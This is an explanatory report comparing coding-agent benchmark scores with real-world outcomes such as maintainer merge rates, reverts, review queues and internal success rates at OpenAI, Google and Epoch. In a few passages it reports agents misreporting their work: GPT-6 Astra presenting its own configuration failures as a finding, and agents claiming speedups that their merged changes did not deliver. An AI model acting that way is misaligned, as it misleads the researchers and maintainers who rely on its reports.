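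New models could still be the main cause even though the curve is smooth, because people switch over several weeks and need time to learn what a new model can do. Jellyfish Research has separate curves for two models. With Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile held steady at 70 to 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, it started lower, rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90, inside the old range. Jellyfish Research credits the new model with extending how long agents can run. But the first people to try a new model may be those who run the longest tasks, in which case the figure would fall as everyone else joined them.

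New users can also change the 99.9th percentile substantially. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February. If the newcomers sent as many messages as the existing users but never ran a long turn, the one-in-a-thousand turn for the whole group would be only a one-in-500 turn for the existing users. If turns also become rarer with length at the rate in the Jellyfish data, where the 99th percentile is 27 minutes and the 99.9th is 94, a 99.9th percentile of 45 minutes would fall to about 31 without anyone changing their habits. Newcomers are therefore enough to explain the decline after mid-January. If they were also arriving in the autumn, turns among established users may have grown by more than the curve shows.

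Anthropic reports that between October and April, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent deploying, configuring and running software rose from 14% to 21%. Deploying and running software often involves waiting for another program to finish.

The best evidence that the models improved comes from Anthropic's own staff, a more stable group than its customers. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude rated both the difficulty of the tasks and whether they succeeded, and the staff's four extra months of practice may explain some of the improvement.

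OpenAI's records show that use depends on more than a model's ability. In one week of June 2026, 28.6% of its staff ran five or more agents at once at some point, and only 10.7% never ran more than one. About two thirds of outside users never ran more than one. Johnston and colleagues argue that if ability alone determined use, people with the same model would use it in similar ways. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and plenty of colleagues to learn from.

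Product settings also affect the records. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, from March 2026, acknowledges that under the old default, users couldn't start a large task and walk away because the agent kept asking for permission. In August, Anthropic made auto mode, which uses an automatic classifier, the default on most plans. For new users, the agent now starts with as much freedom as many earlier users gave it only after hundreds of sessions, so the share of sessions without manual approval no longer measures trust in the same way. Anthropic also reports that business users who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, but they may already have been more productive.

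Better models probably made long turns worth attempting, since few people would leave an agent alone for 45 minutes if it usually failed. But the timing doesn't suggest that model releases determined how fast the figure changed, and changes in users, tasks and settings could each have affected it substantially.

### Long turns and discarded code

The length of a turn can vary for reasons other than the task's difficulty or the user's trust in the agent. Jellyfish Research found an agent that had run for more than three hours because it was waiting for automated builds and tests. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that produces text 2.5 times as fast, which would cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes if the agent spent the whole turn writing.

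Anthropic has an interest in the results because it sells the product it is studying. Its researchers used Claude to classify the sessions and, for privacy reasons, couldn't read the customers' transcripts to check the classifications. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that a few companies hold most of the data and that their published analyses often answer questions the companies chose themselves. In a pilot that year, three outside groups designed studies of Claude use, but Anthropic collected the data.

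Anthropic also cannot see whether anyone used the code. Its June study's strictest measure counted a session as successful only if Claude judged that the user had achieved their aim and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests or a commit. By that measure, 28 to 33% of sessions succeeded when the user had at least intermediate knowledge of the subject, and 15% when the user was a novice. Many of the other sessions may have succeeded without leaving such evidence, and some of the successful ones may have produced code that somebody later threw away.

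Baumann and colleagues followed the code one step further and found that 59.4% of the lines agents wrote were committed, compared with 44.3% in the first version of their dataset, which covered fewer projects and relied more heavily on Claude Code. People deleted most of the rest before committing. The researchers checked 100 of these deletions by hand and found that 92 had not reappeared in the commit in any form. The true share of lines committed is probably lower than 59.4%, because the dataset excludes sessions whose output the developer abandoned entirely.

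## Code that passes the tests but would not be merged

Developers commit only part of the code that agents write, and a benchmark score based on automatic tests doesn't show why. A change may pass the tests and still be too long, break something the tests don't cover, or ignore how the rest of the project works. METR asked open-source maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed their tests, and concluded that the maintainers would have rejected about half.

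### Four maintainers and 296 changes

SWE-bench Verified takes 500 real issues from 12 Python projects and grades an agent's fix with the tests from the original human fix. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 fixes by five models, covering 95 of those issues, all from the maintainers' own projects. Two of them work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). Of the 296 fixes, 265 had passed the tests, and the other 31 were included to check the tests themselves.

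The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, much as they usually do, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a change. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave the main reason. They couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, so METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, and this request favoured the agents.

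METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated about 85% of these fixes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, which means much of the disagreement was over minor improvements. To adjust for this disagreement, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted a model's changes on 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 50%.

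After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, compared with 35 points without it. METR's figures imply that the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the AI changes that had passed the tests, which is somewhat more than half the rate for human changes. The "about half" figure is therefore relative to human code, and the maintainers actually rejected more than half of these AI changes.

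The most serious reason maintainers rejected changes was that they didn't solve the issue. Other changes broke code elsewhere in the project, were verbose or didn't follow the project's standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't fix the problem. They accepted only slightly more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet, though many of Opus 4's attempts failed only on quality rather than failing the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

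METR also calculated time horizons from both sets of results:

| Model | Changes that passed the tests | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

The tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so estimating these horizons takes a good deal of extrapolation. METR trusts the size of the gap but sees only weak evidence for the trend, in which its adjusted merge rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores. A blogger at Entropic Thoughts found that a constant merge rate predicted METR's later results better than a steady rise, and drew the much stronger conclusion that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. Five models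 are too few to support that conclusion. A commenter on *Are LLMs not getting better?* also pointed out that the newest of them, Sonnet 4.5, came before the improvement that many developers noticed with Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

### An earlier comparison on 18 tasks

METR had found a similar gap the year before, on 18 tasks from two of the projects in its slowdown trial. Its *Research Update* (2025) reports that an agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the hidden tests 38% of the time (± 19 percentage points). METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's changes in full and considered none ready to merge.

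Four of those 15 changes had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had gaps in their documentation, three had formatting problems, and two had other quality problems. One had a fault in its core function that the tests had missed. None of these problems was necessarily hard to fix, but each of the 15 changes had at least three kinds of problem.

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each change that had passed the tests. The tasks had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours, so a change counted as a complete failure in the merge rate could still save a developer up to two thirds of the work, not counting the time spent requesting and reading it. These are rough estimates by METR's staff, who know the projects less well than the maintainers do.

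The two studies differ too much for their results, zero and half, to show progress. The human solutions averaged more than 500 changed lines in the first study and about 17 in the second, and the first review penalised missing tests. The choice of model also mattered. A commenter on *METR Research Update*, a LessWrong discussion of the study, described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as perhaps the most notorious model for ignoring what users want.

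### Quality checks on later models

METR's maintainers haven't judged the models of 2026, but two newer benchmarks grade the quality of code as well as its function. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects, with instructions as short as a message from a colleague. Its "basic" solve rate counts attempts that work. The "tasteful" rate counts only those that also avoid unnecessary code, follow the project's habits and compare well enough with an expert's solution. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the share of working attempts that clear the quality checks:

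| Model | Works | Works and clears quality checks | Share of working attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 29.5% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7% | 34.7% | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |

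Among solutions that pass the tests, the share that also clears the quality checks rose from about 40% for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 to a little over 60% for the newest two models. Most of that rise came early, with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8. The gap between the rate of passing the tests and the rate of also clearing the quality checks is still more than 20 percentage points, much as it was for GPT-5.4, because the models now produce more solutions that pass the tests.

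Two language models judge the quality of the code, using thresholds that Snorkel AI set by comparison with human reviewers. Snorkel AI has not published a baseline for human changes like METR's 68%, so these shares can't be compared with METR's "about half".

FrontierCode relies more on maintainers. It is a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks and decided which faults would stop them from merging a change. One task asks the agent to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning but wrote the other lines straight to the error stream. The output is the same, but if somebody later changes where the function sends its text, only the first line will go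 to the new destination. The task's criteria therefore count this as a reason to refuse to merge the code.

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that an attempt scores zero if it has any such fault, and otherwise receives a weighted score for quality. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on the harder version 2.0, while GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% and 42.8%. Other models' scores fell much further, with Kimi K3, for example, dropping from 44.2% to 17.7%.

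Version 2.0 has larger tasks and more checks for thoroughness. In some tasks, the request mentions a bug in one part of the code, and a careful developer would also find and fix the same bug in a neighbouring part. The Base64 bug at Microsoft was similar, and the agent there fixed only the variant described in the issue.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that many of the tests in these benchmarks were written to check one particular change, so they may reject other valid solutions. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, cites a comparison in which an independent judge disagreed with the test result in 32.4% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro, but in only 1.4% on DeepSWE, whose tests were written for the benchmark. A low score on a benchmark like SWE-Bench Pro may therefore understate what an agent can do. METR checked its own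 sample for this error and found a wrongly rejected fix on only one of 27 issues.

### From 80% to 40%, and back up

Suppose that an agent passes the tests on 80% of issues and that maintainers would merge half of those changes as they stand. The share of issues it resolves is then

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

A team with a break-even success rate of 75% would use the agent if it relied on the first figure, but not if it relied on the second.

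But the 40% covers only first drafts. METR's agents had one attempt and never saw a maintainer's comments, whereas people who contribute to open-source projects usually revise their work after review. If the agent in the example can fix three quarters of the refused changes after a reviewer explains what is wrong, it resolves another 30% of the issues, for a total of 70%. The three-quarters rate is invented, but many of the faults in the 2025 study, such as missing documentation, could be fixed after a short comment. METR also thinks better prompts would prevent many of them, and it doesn't regard its result as a limit on what the models can do.

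Most of the agent's changes that Microsoft's .NET maintainers merged had needed revision after review. Each round of revision takes a reviewer's time, which a benchmark score does not measure.

### More changes for the same reviewers

DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, surveys developers every year. According to Harvey's summary in *DORA 2025* (2025), AI increased the amount of software that teams delivered but often made delivery less stable. TechTarget reports that the year before, AI use was associated with slower delivery as well. In the 2025 survey, 59% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their code. This is hard to reconcile with less stable delivery, unless the code is better line by line and the instability comes from the number of changes. A survey can't settle this, and the instability may partly reflect teams in a hurry being quicker to adopt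 AI.

More recent figures come mainly from companies that sell tools to developers. CircleCI, which runs automatic builds and tests, analysed more than 22 million runs from August 2026. Its newsletter Confident Commit reports in *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026) that activity on branches for unfinished work had grown by 40% since the first quarter. Builds of the main code were failing less often than at the start of the year, yet most teams weren't delivering any faster. The newsletter attributes this to work being much easier to start than to review and combine. Pogorelec's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026) cites a JetBrains report in which teams also described pressure on reviews. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) finds quality falling at every stage after the code is written, though Faros is also a vendor describing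 its own sample of companies.

These figures don't include how long a change waits for review, but a standard formula for queues suggests how fast the wait can grow. If reviewers can handle m changes a day, n arrive, and both arrivals and review times vary at random, the average time from submission to the end of the review is

1 / (m − n) days

If reviewers can handle ten changes a day and seven arrive, a change takes a third of a day to get through review. If arrivals rise by 40%, to 9.8 a day, it takes five days. Revisions also add to the load. If half of the original seven changes come back for a second review, the reviewers face 10.5 reviews a day, more than they can do, and the queue grows without end. In practice, people would start to skim or leave some changes unread. At Microsoft, 112 of the agent's pull requests expired because nobody had reviewed them for thirty days.

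Large changes make this worse because they take longer to read. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites a study of 33,000 pull requests by agents, in which the unmerged ones were larger and failed automatic checks more often. Their tasks may also have been harder. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 8,106 pull requests for fixes. Failing tests and incomplete repairs were common problems, but so were timing and the projects' ways of working. Build files (the instructions for turning code into a program) are an easier case. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) found that developers merged most of the agents' changes to them with little editing.

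Some rejections are not evidence about the quality of the code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined changes that open-source maintainers had closed and marked as "AI slop". The maintainers closed most of them without comment or review. When they gave reasons, some had found a failed build or a wrong fix, while others objected to AI-written code on principle or just thought the change looked like AI. A merge rate from projects like these therefore partly measures how willing maintainers are to accept work from agents.

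### After the merge

What happens to code after it is merged is a better test of whether reviewers let too much through. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) follows 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and compares five agents with human developers. Projects reverted (undid) changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes by humans, and changes by Devin about 1.3 times as often. The differences for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were too small to distinguish from chance.

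Files that Claude Code had changed also needed little later work relative to the size of the change, with a median of 0.5 on the study's scale, compared with 5.3 for human changes. Much of this difference probably comes from dividing by size. Files changed by Claude Code had only negligibly fewer later commits than files changed by humans, so Claude Code's changes must have tended to be larger.

This is reassuring about the code that maintainers merged, but it can't be applied to everything agents write, because maintainers had already rejected the changes they considered worst and may have given agents safer tasks. If reviewers become too busy to read closely, the revert rate could rise even if the agents stay the same. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) argues that teams should protect review time because people can't review an unlimited amount of code.

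A change can also stay in place without doing what it was meant to do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes that agents had said would make a program faster. Eighteen did, while nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't have shown the maintainer whether the change worked. A low revert rate doesn't reveal these failures, because maintainers have little reason to revert a harmless change that does nothing.

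Security faults can stay hidden just as long. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a recent benchmark of 150 real vulnerabilities, on which the strongest of six leading agents wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1% of 450 tasks.

### Letting a second model review the code

If human review is the bottleneck, a model could read each change first, though some of the work doesn't need a model. FrontierCode automatically checks whether a project still builds, whether the change touches files it shouldn't, and whether the agent's new tests fail on the old code, as they should if they test the fix. That last check would have exposed the uninformative tests in many of the performance changes.

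Judging style and design is harder to automate. Senior SWE-Bench and FrontierCode both use models for it, but the models in Senior SWE-Bench compare each change with an expert's solution, and those in FrontierCode apply criteria from a developer who spent more than 40 hours on the task. A model reviewing a new pull request at work has neither, so it has to infer what the maintainers would want. It may well miss the same unwritten preferences as the model that wrote the code.

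*SWE-PRBench* (2026) compares AI reviews with human feedback on pull requests. This kind of comparison can measure how many of the human reviewers' points also appear in the AI review. But if the AI review identifies a real fault that the human reviewers missed, it looks like a false alarm unless someone checks it separately.

The value of a second model also depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose 100 changes pass the tests, 50 of them are mergeable, and the reviewing model approves 40 of those 50. If it catches 80% of the bad changes, 10 get through, and 80% of the changes it approves are mergeable. If it makes many of the same mistakes as the first model and catches only 40%, 30 get through, and 57% of the changes it approves are mergeable, which is only slightly better than the 50% without a reviewing model.

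Results on Senior SWE-Bench suggest that models' failures overlap substantially but far from completely. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, reports that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced a working solution of good quality on 33 tasks, or 34.7%, which implies a total of 95 tasks. All three succeeded on 13 tasks and at least one succeeded on 55, so all three failed on 40. If their failures were independent, all three would have failed on only about 26. Two of the models come from the same company, which may add to the overlap. Kelly and colleagues found shared failures among a wider range of models on much simpler questions.

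These are failures to write good code, and a model may be able to spot a fault it would have made itself, especially if it can run the program. Some of the 40 tasks may also have been too hard or too vague for any model. The overlap in failures is a reason to doubt that a second model's approval is independent evidence, but it doesn't show how often reviewers miss the writer's mistakes.

Snorkel AI was also concerned that a judge might favour code from its own family of models. In July it replaced its single judge with a panel of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and averaged their scores. The panel's scores were about 4% lower on average, and more consistent when it judged the same change again. Consistent scores can still be wrong, because both models can overlook the same fault every time.

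A team could test on its own code whether different reviewing models miss the same faults. It would take changes with known faults, written by one model, and give them to reviewing models from the same company and from others. If the reviewers mostly missed the same faults, adding more reviewers would save people little reading. If they missed different ones, people could spend less time on the changes that several models had approved.

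## Agent success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Studies of merged and reverted code cover only finished changes, so they leave out requests for which the agent never produced one. The companies that make the agents can count those failures too, at least for requests from their own employees. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google both published figures from their internal records. OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, although METR's newest tests gave the leading models a time horizon of about a working week.

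### Two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. In October the agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

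OpenAI described its method in a September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). An "agentic classifier" (an AI agent that labels records of other agents' work) judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need, counted only those whose outcome it could establish, and dropped any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including people who build its infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI updated the method for November, so some of these details may have changed.

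Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could skew the measured success rate a good deal. Suppose 30 of every 100 tasks had no clear outcome and agents completed 46% of the other 70. The true success rate would be 32% if all the uncertain tasks had failed and 62% if they had all succeeded.

Counting only unaided successes also lowers the figures. In the six months before the September report, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that were still true in October, an unaided rate of 35% would mean researchers eventually succeeded on more than 70% of these tasks. Agents probably need less help now, which would lower the total. Still, a researcher who corrects an agent once and then uses its work would be unlikely to consider the task a failure.

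### Monitoring runs and writing inference code

Success also depended heavily on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed on 75% of those that involved inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. This is probably because monitoring a run mostly requires reading logs and reporting problems, while inference code has to produce the right output and run fast on particular hardware.

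Because the difference is so large, a change in what people ask for can make agents appear to improve. Suppose researchers request only these two kinds of work. If monitoring grows from a fifth of their requests to two fifths, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 47% without the agents getting better at either. OpenAI's September report shows that researchers used agents much more for monitoring in August than in January, though use grew in every category. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks also changed between March and October, and that researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate.

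A change in the mix of requests is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 23% to 46%. In the two-task example, monitoring would have to go from none of the requests to about two fifths of them to raise the rate from 25% to 46%. OpenAI also released stronger models during those months, but the figures don't show how much of the gain came from them.

### Google's engineers and Gemini 4 Argon

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a news summary of the company's announcement, reports that Google's engineers who used the model in Antigravity, its tool for coding with agents, increased their submissions of agent-written code by more than 35%. They also reduced rollbacks, in which a team undoes a change, by nearly a third.

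If that means a third fewer rollbacks in total, the rollback rate per submission fell by about half, because there were also 35% more submissions. If Google had already divided by the number of submissions, the rate fell by only a third. Both measures, like the revert rates of merged code, leave out attempts that engineers discarded before submitting.

In one example, the Chrome team used Argon to separate the code that handles web pages from an old folder of roughly 6 million lines. According to Google, the work took weeks instead of months. The job was much longer than any task in OpenAI's figures, but engineers guided the work, and the example doesn't show how many of the agent's steps needed correction.

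Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It does find that AI is automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

### Where the ratios of 33 and 41 come from

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), published three days after OpenAI's report, uses the two companies' data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do at work. Naam compares time horizons at 80% success and finds that the horizon implied by benchmarks is 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's internal records and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. The Google data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

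The benchmark horizons in this comparison are Naam's estimates, not METR's measurements. Naam converts a model's combined benchmark score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the time horizon that METR would probably find for a model with that score. The ratio is this estimated horizon divided by the internal horizon.

Naam also makes a second comparison, with the best models available on 1 September. Their estimated 80% horizon was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If Naam used the same internal horizons for the first comparison, the other benchmark horizons follow by multiplication:

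| 80% horizon | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| From internal records | 12 min | 9 min |
| From benchmarks, for matching models | 6.6 h (33 times) | 6.2 h (41 times) |
| From benchmarks, for the best models on 1 September | 26.7 h (133 times) | 26.7 h (177 times) |

The ratios of 33 and 41 are the better test of benchmarks, because they are based on the benchmark estimate for the models that the employees used. The larger ratios also include the difference between those models and the best available. Naam gives ratios of 111 and 114 for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, but those test a forecast, not a benchmark.

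OpenAI's two success rates for October can be used to roughly check the 12-minute figure, because two points determine METR's logistic curve. This check assumes that the typical task lengths in the two groups are 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours, the geometric means of each group's limits. The odds of success are 0.46/0.54, or 0.85, for the shorter tasks and 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, for the longer ones. Doubling the length therefore divides the odds by 1.58, which makes the steepness b about 0.66. The resulting curve has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

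That is close to Naam's 12 minutes, but the 80% figure is sensitive to small changes in the success rate because it concerns tasks much shorter than those used to calculate it. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes. At 37%, it would have been just under 10 minutes. The same difference would have changed the 50% horizon only from 2 hours 19 minutes to 2 hours 6 minutes.

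The gap between benchmarks and work is also smaller at 50% success. A 40-hour working week is about 18 times OpenAI's internal horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes. That gap is still very large, but calculating it doesn't require extrapolating to short tasks.

### Growth at 50% and at 80%

Naam also argues that the gap is widening. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts predicted. The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. From March to October, the 80% horizon grew by only about 30%, which supports Naam's argument, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold. METR's trend for models since 2023 would have given about 3.2-fold growth in its 50% horizon over those seven months, so OpenAI's internal 50% horizon grew only somewhat more slowly.

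Some requests can't succeed however good the agent is. The data may be missing, the researcher may have misunderstood the problem, or the agent may lack permission to use a system it needs. Benchmarks contain few tasks like this, because their designers try to remove them. If a share u of requests is impossible and the agent's success rate on the others is Q, the overall rate is

P = (1 − u) × Q

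When u is 20%, an agent needs to complete every possible task to reach 80% overall, so even an excellent agent would have a very short 80% horizon. The effect on the 50% horizon is smaller. If 15% of requests in each of OpenAI's two groups were impossible, the horizons for the remaining tasks would be as follows:

| Horizon | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, all requests | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6 times |
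| 80%, all requests | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3 times |
| 50%, without the impossible 15% | 65 min | 3 h 31 min | 3.2 times |
| 80%, without the impossible 15% | 17 min | 34 min | 1.9 times |

The 15% figure is invented, but it is enough to double October's 80% horizon and raise the growth of the 50% horizon to METR's trend. The lower figures better reflect everyday use, because developers still have to deal with impossible requests, but they are a poor measure of how fast the agents are improving.

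### How much of the gap is real?

Naam's critics raised the problem of impossible tasks, and an addendum to the article responds to it. Impossible tasks alone can't account for a ratio of 33. An agent with an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours should complete more than 80% of two-to-four-hour tasks. For its success rate to fall to OpenAI's 46%, more than 42% of the requests would have to be impossible. Agents completed 79% of the monitoring tasks, so at least that share was possible, and it would be surprising if nearly half of the researchers' other requests were impossible.

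Another objection is that the capability index isn't designed to predict how long a task an agent can finish, and converting it to METR's scale adds error. METR avoided this problem with GPT-5.4 by measuring its 80% horizon directly, at 54 minutes. OpenAI's researchers had stronger models by October, yet their internal 80% horizon was about 12 minutes by Naam's figures or 16 by the calculation above. Without the index, the benchmark horizon would still be about four times the internal one, instead of 33 times, though this understates the gap because GPT-5.4 is an older model.

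The two horizons may also be based on different measures of human time. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may be for someone who already knows it. A task listed as 20 minutes might then take one of METR's contractors an hour. Removing 15% of requests as impossible, as in the previous example, raises the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 34. Also tripling the human times would raise it to about 100 minutes, and the benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours would then be only four times as long.

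People's choice of tasks could raise or lower the success rate. If researchers keep the easy work for themselves or try more ambitious requests as agents improve, the records understate the agents' ability. Suppose an agent completes 80% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones, and researchers request equal numbers of each. Its successor completes 90% and 40%, but researchers now make three quarters of their requests hard ones. The overall success rate rises only from 50% to 52.5%, although the new agent is much better at both kinds of task.

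Researchers can save time by delegating many tasks that agents often fail. If a task takes three hours by hand, and writing the request and checking the result take half an hour, delegating saves time on average when the agent succeeds more than 17% of the time. A low average success rate may therefore partly reflect sensible decisions to try such tasks. This applies less to short tasks, where writing the request takes up more of the possible saving.

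Each of these corrections is uncertain, and they overlap. Together they could plausibly remove most of the 33-fold ratio, but probably not all of it, because agents do worse on messy work than on tidy tests. Naam points out that benchmarks select for tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and he credits METR with recognising the problem. Kinniment and colleagues themselves say that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

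Public models give only modest support to the remaining objection, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 just below them (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing no directly comparable completion rates for its own staff.

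Anthropic does publish how much of its research work Claude leads. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad request, under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings. The share is measured against all the research work, including work that nobody delegated to Claude, and is weighted by how long the work takes people. If people gave an agent half of their work and it succeeded on half of that, it would lead a quarter of the total. So 26% at Anthropic isn't necessarily worse than 46% at OpenAI.

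### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested agents on some of its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic, planning a research project and drafting a short article. Staff marked the results against lists of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task to the model.

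Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task. A later round included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leading models on Epoch's index. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of these two nor any of the four other models met the standard for an employee.

Meeting 65% of the requirements is much further from a finished task than it sounds. If a task has ten requirements and the model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only about once in 74 attempts. It would need about a 93% chance on each to meet all ten half the time. Hong and colleagues add that models may be meeting the easier requirements, so the remaining 35% could take much more than 35% of the effort.

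In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. The agent then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Its code ran and produced numbers, so an automatic test might well have passed the work, but a researcher who trusted the result would have drawn a false conclusion. In another task, Fable 5.1's main weakness was taste. It was given many examples of Epoch's style but produced a cluttered chart, while a designer made a clean, simple one.

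The trial is biased against the models. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch removes each task once a model can do it, the models will keep failing the tasks that remain. The sample of eleven tasks is also small. A model with a true success rate of 24% would still have about a 5% chance of failing all eleven, so the October result is consistent both with an agent that never meets the standard and with one that meets it a fifth of the time.

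### Forty-one per cent of freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional would. According to a reader's comment under the article by Hong and colleagues, it covers 240 projects in 23 fields, many of them outside software. In 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 on 1.7%. The commenter attributes 45.6% of the failures to work below professional standard and 35.7% to incomplete or malformed files.

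In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on freelance work, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place on the capability index, each scored about 21%. This offers some support for the idea that Anthropic's strongest models do better on real work than their benchmark scores suggest, but the results don't include GPT-6.2 Astra, which would be a fairer comparison for Fable 5.2.

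Fable 5.2 can produce professional work on two in five freelance projects and still not meet Epoch's standard, because Epoch's tasks depend more on the taste and habits of one organisation, which an agent has to infer from examples. A freelance client has to give an outsider enough information to do the job. A software team's own work is often more like Epoch's tasks, because it follows conventions that nobody has written down.

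The growth from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year strongly suggests that real work is changing noticeably. A team that tried delegating these projects in 2025 would have given up, but it might now delegate many of them if it could check the results quickly.

### Fast progress with agents that often fail

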